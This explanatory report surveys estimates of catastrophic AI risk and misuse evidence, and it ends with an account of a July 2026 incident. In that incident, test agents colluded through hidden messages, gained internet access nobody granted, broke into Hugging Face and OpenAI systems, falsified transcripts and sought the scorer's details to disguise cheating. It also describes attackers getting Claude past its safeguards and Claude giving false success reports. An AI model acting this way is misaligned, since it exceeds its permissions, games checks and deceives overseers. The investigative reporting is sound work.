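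Most researchers worry first about harms other than extinction. Among the 2024 respondents, 83% thought that AI-made false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The two results are compatible, since a person can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about problems that are already happening.

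### How wording and missing answers affect the figures

On the three extinction questions of 2023, respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave slightly higher answers than those asked about extinction from AI by any route. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Chance may explain part of the small gap, but answers to the narrower question should still have been lower. The likeliest reason they were not is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

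Other wording effects are far larger. In 2023, respondents' forecasts gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, rather than every task, the date was 2116. The dates were almost 70 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of some very unlikely events for comparison.

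That experiment gives some support to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objected to how AI Impacts framed its question. A researcher who has never thought about the question may write 5% to mean "very unlikely", when a proper comparison would have led to 0.01%. But AI researchers use probabilities more than most people do, and those who had thought hardest about AI risk gave higher figures. If inexperience with small numbers were inflating the results, we would expect this group to give lower ones.

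There is also direct evidence that the respondents are not very good forecasters. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Less than three years later, people were using AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?" (2026).

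Non-response is harder to assess. About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, so the 47% of respondents who gave at least 10% on the general question make up only about 7% of everyone contacted. The share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7%, if no non-respondents would have answered that way, to 92%, if all of them would have. These figures alone can't narrow the range, so the survey's value depends on who did not take part and why.

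Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the result did not come about because worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks. The organisers paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction question. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else.

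This is good evidence that campaigners did not create the 5% figure. It is weaker evidence about researchers who ignore surveys on the future of AI because they consider such forecasts worthless. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and a very small informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of those who did not reply. The 2024 survey probably includes too few researchers from frontier developers, which now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds names. Several of these researchers issued some of the gravest warnings of 2026, so the shortage could make the published figures too low.

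### Forecasters and experts in argument

People who build AI have no special training in predicting its effects on the world. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament to compare experts with superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate about world events in earlier competitions. Participants exchanged arguments and tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%, almost eight times as high. The median among fifteen specialists in existential risk was 4.75%. The groups were small, and the uncertainty range around the AI experts' median was wide, from 0.49% to 10%. It slightly overlapped the superforecasters' range, which ended at 0.75%.

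The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting events over most of a century. FRI later checked some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts. In 2022 the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both estimates were far too low, especially the superforecasters'. This is some evidence against their 0.38% estimate, but a person can underestimate what machines will do and still be right that people will keep control of them.

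FRI then tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. In 2023 it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to read and argue for eight weeks. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which still left the concerned group's figure more than 160 times as high.

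The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But on average they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The agents that entered Hugging Face in July 2026 showed some of these abilities when they obtained internet access that nobody had given them, but this falls well short of surviving a determined attempt to shut them down.

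Much of the disagreement concerned questions that no test will settle by 2030. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, as it usually has, leaving time to respond to problems as they appeared. The concerned group thought very capable systems could change it too fast for that. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or wellbeing, the groups' estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Many of the sceptics evidently doubt that advanced AI will destroy humanity this century but do not think it is safe.

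FRI now also runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, whose specific predictions about AI it can score later. This partly answers Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Nobody could score a correct forecast of extinction, but being repeatedly right about nearer events is some reason to trust a forecaster. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that in late spring 2026 FRI asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg considered the panel the best attempt at an answer and concluded that AI would probably not kill everyone, but that the odds were still worryingly high. Portfolio adds that the panel's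 median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The dispute about danger is therefore partly about how fast AI will advance, and the panel can settle some of that within a few years.

### Are the sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk from AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who took part, two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which he carried out the study.

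Field asked participants how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers tended to form two clusters. People who viewed AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who viewed it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many respondents did not fit neatly into either group. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both.

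In Field's study, only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The term refers to Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about resources and survival. People less familiar with it were more likely to think the risks overstated. Field also asked about scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that idea, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

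Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" is only weakly correlated with thinking the risks overstated. The correlation is −0.23, which when squared means that differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The comparison on scalable oversight depends on roughly 25 people who knew the idea, and 15% of them is about four people.

A stronger correlation would still not show that learning the concepts makes people worried. Worry could instead lead people to read about the danger and learn the concepts. Occupation could also explain both, since safety researchers learn the vocabulary for their jobs and often chose those jobs out of concern. Familiarity with an argument also doesn't show that the argument is good, just as astrology believers' greater knowledge of astrological terms gives astronomers no reason to change their minds.

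Field's study also tested whether warnings change opinions, by randomly assigning participants to read one of three short warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to show that the warnings had any effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but FRI's sceptics barely changed their views after eight weeks of argument, and the median answer from AI Impacts respondents who had hardly thought about the subject was the same as everyone else's. Unfamiliarity may explain some casual dismissals, but it can't explain why LeCun, who has debated the subject in public for years, remains unconvinced.

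### What technology leaders and researchers have said

Musk gave his estimate at a conference in March 2024, and Amodei gave his at an Axios event in September 2025. Field cites the estimates of LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control a superintelligence. The remaining figures in the table date from the public alarm after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026.

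| Speaker | Date | Probability | Event | Time span or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 2023 | Under 1% | Existential catastrophe | None given |
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI ends humanity | None given |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2024 | 99% | Existential catastrophe | None given |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
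| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Autumn 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Autumn 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

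Several of these people added qualifications that headlines tend to omit. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and said nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hubinger, whose figure the Los Angeles Times put in its headline, was speaking for himself, not his employer. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported that he considers the risk from present models low. Yudkowsky declines to give a percentage.

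The table is also not a fair sample of opinion. Nanda and Irving spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that found its interviewees through its own contacts. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the organisers admit that safety teams are over-represented and that most people who agreed to talk had something to say.

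Forecasts such as Hinton's 10% and Williams's 70% cannot be compared directly. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Williams reportedly assumed there would be neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown, so the comparison depends on how likely he thinks that is. Suppose, with invented figures, that he gives this assumption a 10% chance of coming true and puts the risk at 2% otherwise. His overall probability of extinction within three years would then be 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.088, or about 9%. That is lower than Hinton's figure, which also covers a period more than three times as long. If Williams thinks the assumption will almost certainly come true, he is much more pessimistic than Hinton.

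The same percentage can refer to very different dangers. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* mentions Hinton's 10% alongside another 10%, from an MIT AI Risk Initiative study of more than 270 experts. The experts estimated the chance that, without further safeguards, AI would cause more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. A single computer failure could meet that condition without killing anyone, and could cost less than Hurricane Katrina did. The experts were also a specialised group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), evidently the same study, records that 269 of the 272 had at least two years' experience of work on AI risk.

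It can also be unclear whether a p(doom) estimate assumes that the technology will arrive. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish the probability of extinction this century from the probability of extinction once AI can outperform people at all economically valuable work. One person might give such AI a 2% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, while another is certain that it will arrive but puts the danger at 1%. Both have a p(doom) of 1%, but if the technology arrived tomorrow, the first person's would jump to 50% and the second's would not change. Critics who give a low number because powerful AI seems far off should therefore raise it as the systems improve, but those who give one because they trust people to control the systems have no such reason to.

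Chatbots' estimates of the risk vary much less than researchers' do. Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among researchers. Answers were somewhat higher from more expensive models, but not from newer ones. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, including the published surveys, so their agreement adds little independent evidence about the risk.

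## How people could use powerful AI for harm, and what the evidence shows

Most p(doom) figures combine the risk of an AI that disobeys everyone with the risk of an AI that obeys a murderer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei separates the two with a thought experiment. He imagines that a new country appears around 2027 with 50 million inhabitants, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, and that it can take ten steps for every one that others take. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about and gives five answers.

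The country might have hostile aims of its own, which is the danger of losing control. Terrorists might hire its members as mercenaries to cause destruction. A dictator or a company might own it and use it to dominate everyone else. Even a peaceful country might be so productive that it puts people elsewhere out of work and concentrates wealth. The speed of change might also have indirect effects that nobody foresees. All of these risks involve the same abilities. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained on the day the essay came out, such machines could produce anything from words and videos to biological agents and weapons systems.

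Among other company heads, Musk has stressed weapons and the loss of purpose, while Altman and LeCun have more often warned about a few companies controlling the technology.

### Motive, ability and an obedient expert

Musk promised everyone a genie, and Amodei writes about everyone having a "superintelligent genius in their pocket". Amodei thinks this would be wonderful for most purposes, but his argument about misuse concerns the few people who would use it to kill. He traces that argument to an essay the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about 25 years earlier.

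Killing a very large number of people takes both motive and ability. Few people have the motive, and few have had the ability, because the most destructive weapons have required rare materials, long training and discipline. People with the ability may also be less likely than others to have the motive. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable personality, and so has a lot to lose. An obedient AI system with expert knowledge would give the ability to anyone who asked, including people who have the motive but could never have acquired the skill themselves.

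There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, but failed even though one of its senior members had trained in virology at Kyoto University. Amodei thinks this failure shows how much the difficulty of producing biological weapons has protected people.

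Suppose, using invented numbers, that a billion people use an AI system and 100 of them want to cause mass harm. If 1% of those 100 have the ability to do it, one user is dangerous. If the system gives half of them the ability, 50 users are dangerous, although nobody has become more malicious. Suppose also that each dangerous user has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack in any year. The chance of at least one attack then rises from 1% a year to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Over ten years, it rises from about 10% to more than 99%.

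If safeguards stopped nine in ten of the 49 newly able people, about six able people would remain in all, and the yearly chance would be about 6%. Imperfect safeguards are well worth having, but they would not restore the original level of safety.

Studies of past attackers show that many terrorists have been fairly well educated, which may seem to contradict the argument that people with the motive for an attack rarely have the ability. Amodei answers that this is to be expected if attacks are hard, because those who succeed must have had the ability and those who lack it leave little trace. People who commit crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings, often could not have managed anything more complicated.

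Amodei gives more weight to the objection that people with the motive may not want this kind of weapon. A disease might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Even with AI guidance, an attack would take months of careful work, and most disturbed people lack the patience for it. If the objection is right, each able person's yearly chance of attacking would be lower than the 1% in the example. At 0.01%, the 50 able people would together produce a yearly risk of only about 0.5%.

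Nobody knows the real figure, and research on terrorism offers limited help. Veilleux-Lepage (2026), a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, notes that scholars of AI and terrorism have said remarkably little about attackers whose grievances and targets don't fit familiar ideological categories. Amodei adds that murderers copy one another, so the methods they favour change even when technology doesn't. For example, serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as it became widely possible, but he considers killers' lack of interest very flimsy protection.

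### Biology

The jump from 1% to 50% in the example is easier to investigate than people's motives. When Anthropic first warned about biological weapons in 2023, sceptics replied that all the necessary information was already on Google. Amodei says this was never true of the practical know-how. Sceptics then argued that models might supply theory but couldn't help anyone do the work.

Written tests can't settle that, because a person may know every step of a procedure and still fail to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore tested beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,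 with the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological answers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions beyond the goals and safety training.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. The range of uncertainty runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

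The partial results look somewhat better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Models often gave wrong answers when the work required exact designs. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

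Amodei wrote that Anthropic's own measurements from mid-2025 suggested a larger benefit, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. A doubling is within the trial's range, but a tripling is unlikely, at least for beginners using those models. He doesn't describe in his essay how Anthropic measured this, and Hong and colleagues say that earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, were very small or covered only short tasks. The trial is therefore the better evidence about novices in 2025, but it provides little evidence about trained people or the much stronger models of late 2026. The organisers also provided a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find, and the tasks stopped well short of making a weapon.

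Anthropic was concerned enough to release Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and several models after it, under stricter protections. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science degree in another subject through the whole process of producing a biological weapon. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" the computer-security risks that had already appeared. These are a developer's judgements about its own products, and no one has publicly documented a biological attack carried out with AI help. But Anthropic spends money acting on these judgements. Its main safeguard is a second program, called a classifier, which checks the model's output for dangerous biological content and blocks it. For some models, the classifier accounts for almost 5% of the cost of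 answering users.

That cost also gives companies a reason not to use a classifier, and no law required one when Amodei wrote. If one company drops its classifier to save money, an attacker can use that company's model, however careful the others are. Governments can also require firms that make genetic material to order to screen those orders, which would hinder attackers whether or not they used AI. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 such firms filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus.

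Better medicine could also protect people. In his April essay *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls for countermeasures that work against any pathogen, since no AI company can prevent every misuse by itself. AI could help researchers develop vaccines faster, and better air purification could slow the spread of an unidentified disease. But a contagious disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop a treatment and get that treatment to millions of people. Unless AI makes that response extremely fast, attackers keep an advantage even when defenders have the same tools.

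Mirror life is the biological danger that comes closest to an existential risk, since even a terrible ordinary epidemic would probably leave survivors. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Scientists warned in 2024 that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Existing organisms might be unable to break down these bacteria, which in the worst case could crowd out other life. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than those of early 2026 might lead to their creation sooner. The science is very uncertain, and the warning is more a reason for caution in research than a forecast.

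### Computer attacks

People have already used AI for serious computer attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by disguising the purpose of their requests. Claude also produced false reports of success, so the attackers had to check its results.

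This campaign differs from the lone killer example because the state spies already had skill and motive. AI saved them labour, which let a small team attack many targets at once. The skill was also becoming easier to obtain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that models completed about half of its apprentice-level security tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

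By June 2026, Amodei was describing Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, as proof "beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance. He wrote in an essay that the model revealed real risks to banks, infrastructure and national security, but he gave no measurements, and the claim also advertises the model. Still, the espionage case makes it hard to dismiss the danger as hypothetical.

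The argument that defenders gain the same tools is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biology. A company that finds a flaw in its software before attackers do can fix it and send the fix to every customer at almost no cost. Altman wants companies to use their models quickly to secure open-source software, which many other programs depend on. Amodei thinks defence has a reasonable chance of keeping up, and that cyberattacks are much less likely than diseases to kill people. But customers have to install the fixes, and a hospital with old equipment may take months to do so. A country with far better AI than any other might also overwhelm defenders who could have coped with an equally equipped attacker.

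### Persuasion

Scammers and propagandists need their victims to cooperate, so they benefit from AI that is good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a control group that chatted about a non-political topic.

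| Persuader | Number of people | Points moved |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| The returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | None | About 13 |

Every group of people except the random workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. In their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. No individual worker or debater did reliably better than the AI.

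The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false, which would help anyone trying to mislead them.

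In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Participants were paid and had agreed to the conversation, whereas a voter can ignore a message or stop reading. The experiments also tested only written persuasion, so a canvasser talking to people in person may still do better than AI. The results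 show that AI can beat skilled people at one kind of persuasion, but not that it can permanently change a country's opinions.

Because the effects fade, someone who wants lasting influence needs to reach the same people repeatedly. Amodei worries about a personal AI assistant that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes all their opinions. The companies that run such assistants already have this regular contact with users, which a stranger with a persuasive chatbot lacks.

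### Taking and keeping power

Amodei's greatest fear about destruction is small groups, and his greatest fear about seizing power is governments and large companies. A single attacker can do great damage if the damage is much harder to prevent than to cause. Anyone who wants to rule has to overcome everybody else, which favours those who already have the most computers, money and soldiers.

Writing in a personal capacity on a blog run by OpenAI, Dean Ball (2026) argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that AI might remove an old limit on rulers' power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police willing to enforce their orders, officials to administer them and workers whose taxes pay for it all. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, software could replace officials, and the output of data centres could replace workers' taxes. A government would then have much less reason to bargain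 with its people, and elections might continue without giving voters much influence.

In Amodei's more detailed account of the tools, armed drones could follow every citizen, and a surveillance system could read billions of messages and list the people who disagree with the government, even those who never said so directly. Propaganda could adapt to each reader, and an AI adviser could coordinate all of this. Some of these tools exist in weaker forms. China already uses AI for surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs, and both sides in Ukraine use drones, though most are not fully autonomous. But no government can yet do without human enforcers, so Ball's argument is about what might become possible.

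Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He argues that nuclear weapons might not deter a conqueror, because AI might find ways to weaken the deterrent, or a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment to use it. Other countries could defend themselves with their own AI, but whoever has the most advanced AI might pull further ahead by using it to build better AI. Even a balance of power between several states wouldn't protect people from their own governments.

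Amodei's main remedy is to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China while arming democracies with AI. This would also benefit American AI companies by holding back their Chinese rivals. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) praises his proposals but doubts that the leaders of AI companies are the best people to defer to. A more basic weakness, which Amodei admits, is that democracies could turn the same weapons on their own citizens, with only a handful of people needed to operate them. In June he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and giving anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

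Altman puts more of his hope in wide access. He prefers a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way to one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. But OpenAI would still control any system that ran on its computers, even if everyone used it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could influence public debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every customer had equal access. Altman accepts part of this, since he also wants the most important decisions to be made through democratic processes, and not only by AI laboratories.

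### Open release

Publishing a model's files gives people more independence from its maker than an account does. They can run the model on their own computers, examine it and change it, and the maker can't cut them off or quietly change the slant of its answers. Competitors, universities and small countries can also build on a published model without paying to train one. LeCun has argued for years that if governments regulate open models out of existence, a few companies in California and China will control most of what people read and see.

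The same independence helps attackers, because a company's classifier works only while the model runs on the company's computers. Anyone who has the model's files can run it without the classifier, or train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. In the invented example, safeguards reduced the number of people able to cause harm from 50 to about six, but an equally capable open model could raise it back to 50. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data is a more durable protection because users can't simply switch it off, though they may be able to supply the missing material themselves.

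OpenAI faced an early version of this choice in 2019, when it was nervous about publishing the files of GPT-2, a text-writing model that now looks primitive. Altman wrote in 2026 that this was "a misplaced worry". Supporters of open release can fairly cite it as a false alarm and ask for evidence that a particular model adds to what people can already find or do. They are right to ask this about each release, and the biology trial is a good example of how to answer it. But we can infer almost nothing from GPT-2 about the risks of releasing a model that can do a security expert's work.

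Open release may also protect less against concentrated power than LeCun hopes. A lone attacker might need only one copy of a dangerous model, but a small country trying to balance a great power would need to run millions, and open release doesn't provide the data centres to do that. Releasing the most capable models could therefore give attackers the full benefit of those models while leaving much of the imbalance between states in place. The trade-off looks better for weaker models, because releasing them adds little to an attacker's abilities and still prevents a few companies from controlling everyday uses such as search, teaching and translation.

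Ball thinks a society has gone wrong if any malicious person can easily harm thousands, or if a few companies determine how the economy works. One compromise would be to delay releasing a model's files until defenders have had time to use it. That would work fairly well for computer security, since companies can fix flaws within months, but six months is a short time to prepare for a new disease.

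### Jobs, wealth and purpose

AI could also harm people without anyone misusing it. Amodei thinks it might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, and he too calls this "a double-edged sword". In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

Economists have good reasons to distrust such predictions. When machines took over most farm work, each worker could do much more of the rest, and wages rose. If a machine does 90% of a job, a person can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Once machines did nearly all farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei thinks AI will be different because it is advancing faster and affects many kinds of mental work at once. A young accountant who loses a job may find that AI has also taken similar jobs in law and consulting. AI companies also look for tasks their models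 do badly and train the next models to do them, which removes tasks that people would have taken on.

Even if AI becomes better than people at everything, the principle of comparative advantage suggests that people will still have work, but that work might not pay enough to live on. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still benefits from having one, because her hours are limited and an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. AI labor is less limited, because a company can run another copy whenever it has the chips and electricity. Suppose a copy could do a day's bookkeeping for $5. Few employers would then pay a person much more than that for the same work.

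The effects seen so far are much milder. In January 2026 Amodei agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. Economists at Stanford University found an early sign of displacement in American payroll records in 2025. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. That fits Amodei's concern about entry-level jobs, but it is far smaller than a loss of half of them, and a study of this kind can't easily rule out other reasons why employers hired fewer beginners.

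Wealth may become concentrated even if most people keep working. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of the American economy's yearly output, which would be roughly $600 billion today. Musk had passed that by January 2026, with about $700 billion, before AI had much effect on the economy. Amodei fears that trillion-dollar fortunes would let a few people control government policy, and that workers whose labour nobody needed could no longer protest by withholding it. He wants higher taxes on those who gain the most, and warns billionaires that if they oppose a good version of these taxes, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".

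Even with a generous tax system, people would face the question Musk put to Sunak about what they would live for. Amodei expects them to find purpose in projects and relationships they love, whether or not a machine could do better. He points out that people still devote their lives to chess and Go, although computers have beaten the best players for years. He is less sure about subtler harms, such as people becoming addicted to AI companions or letting an AI tell them what to do all day. The chess comparison is reassuring about purpose, but few chess players earn their living from the game, so the comparison applies only once people have another income.

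## Summer 2026: AI agents that went beyond their instructions

Misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs can all result from AI that does exactly what its owner wants. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers without either company intending it. The models were working as agents, meaning that software let them use tools and take many steps without asking anyone. Both companies were testing how well the models could hack. The tests were faulty, so people disagree about how much the models were to blame.

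### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents through a test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions made clear that an agent could use only that flaw and would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had left out many of the safeguards in its customer products to find out what the models could do without them.

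Many of the tasks were impossible. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with the safety group Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that ExploitGym's designers estimate that nobody could exploit 30–40% of the programs in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

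Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages, and some gained internet access. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers broke into its servers on 11 July, spread through its systems and obtained some private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Meanwhile, agents had targeted OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers, and an alert the same day finally led staff to investigate. OpenAI connected the two intrusions on 20 July and told the public the next day.

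Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning each agent wrote before acting. It also chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it. The findings about motives and some of the numbers, such as the count of transcripts that agents had falsified, depend heavily on Sol's judgement.

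### What the agents were after

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan offered an early explanation in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, an essay for The Guardian. They wrote that the AI had behaved like a genie by taking its goal of scoring as high as possible literally and breaking into Hugging Face to get the answers.

METR found that most of the agents had a different main motive, which was to make a cheat look legitimate. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But the agents had read the published ExploitGym paper, and they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly, so they hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face's servers.

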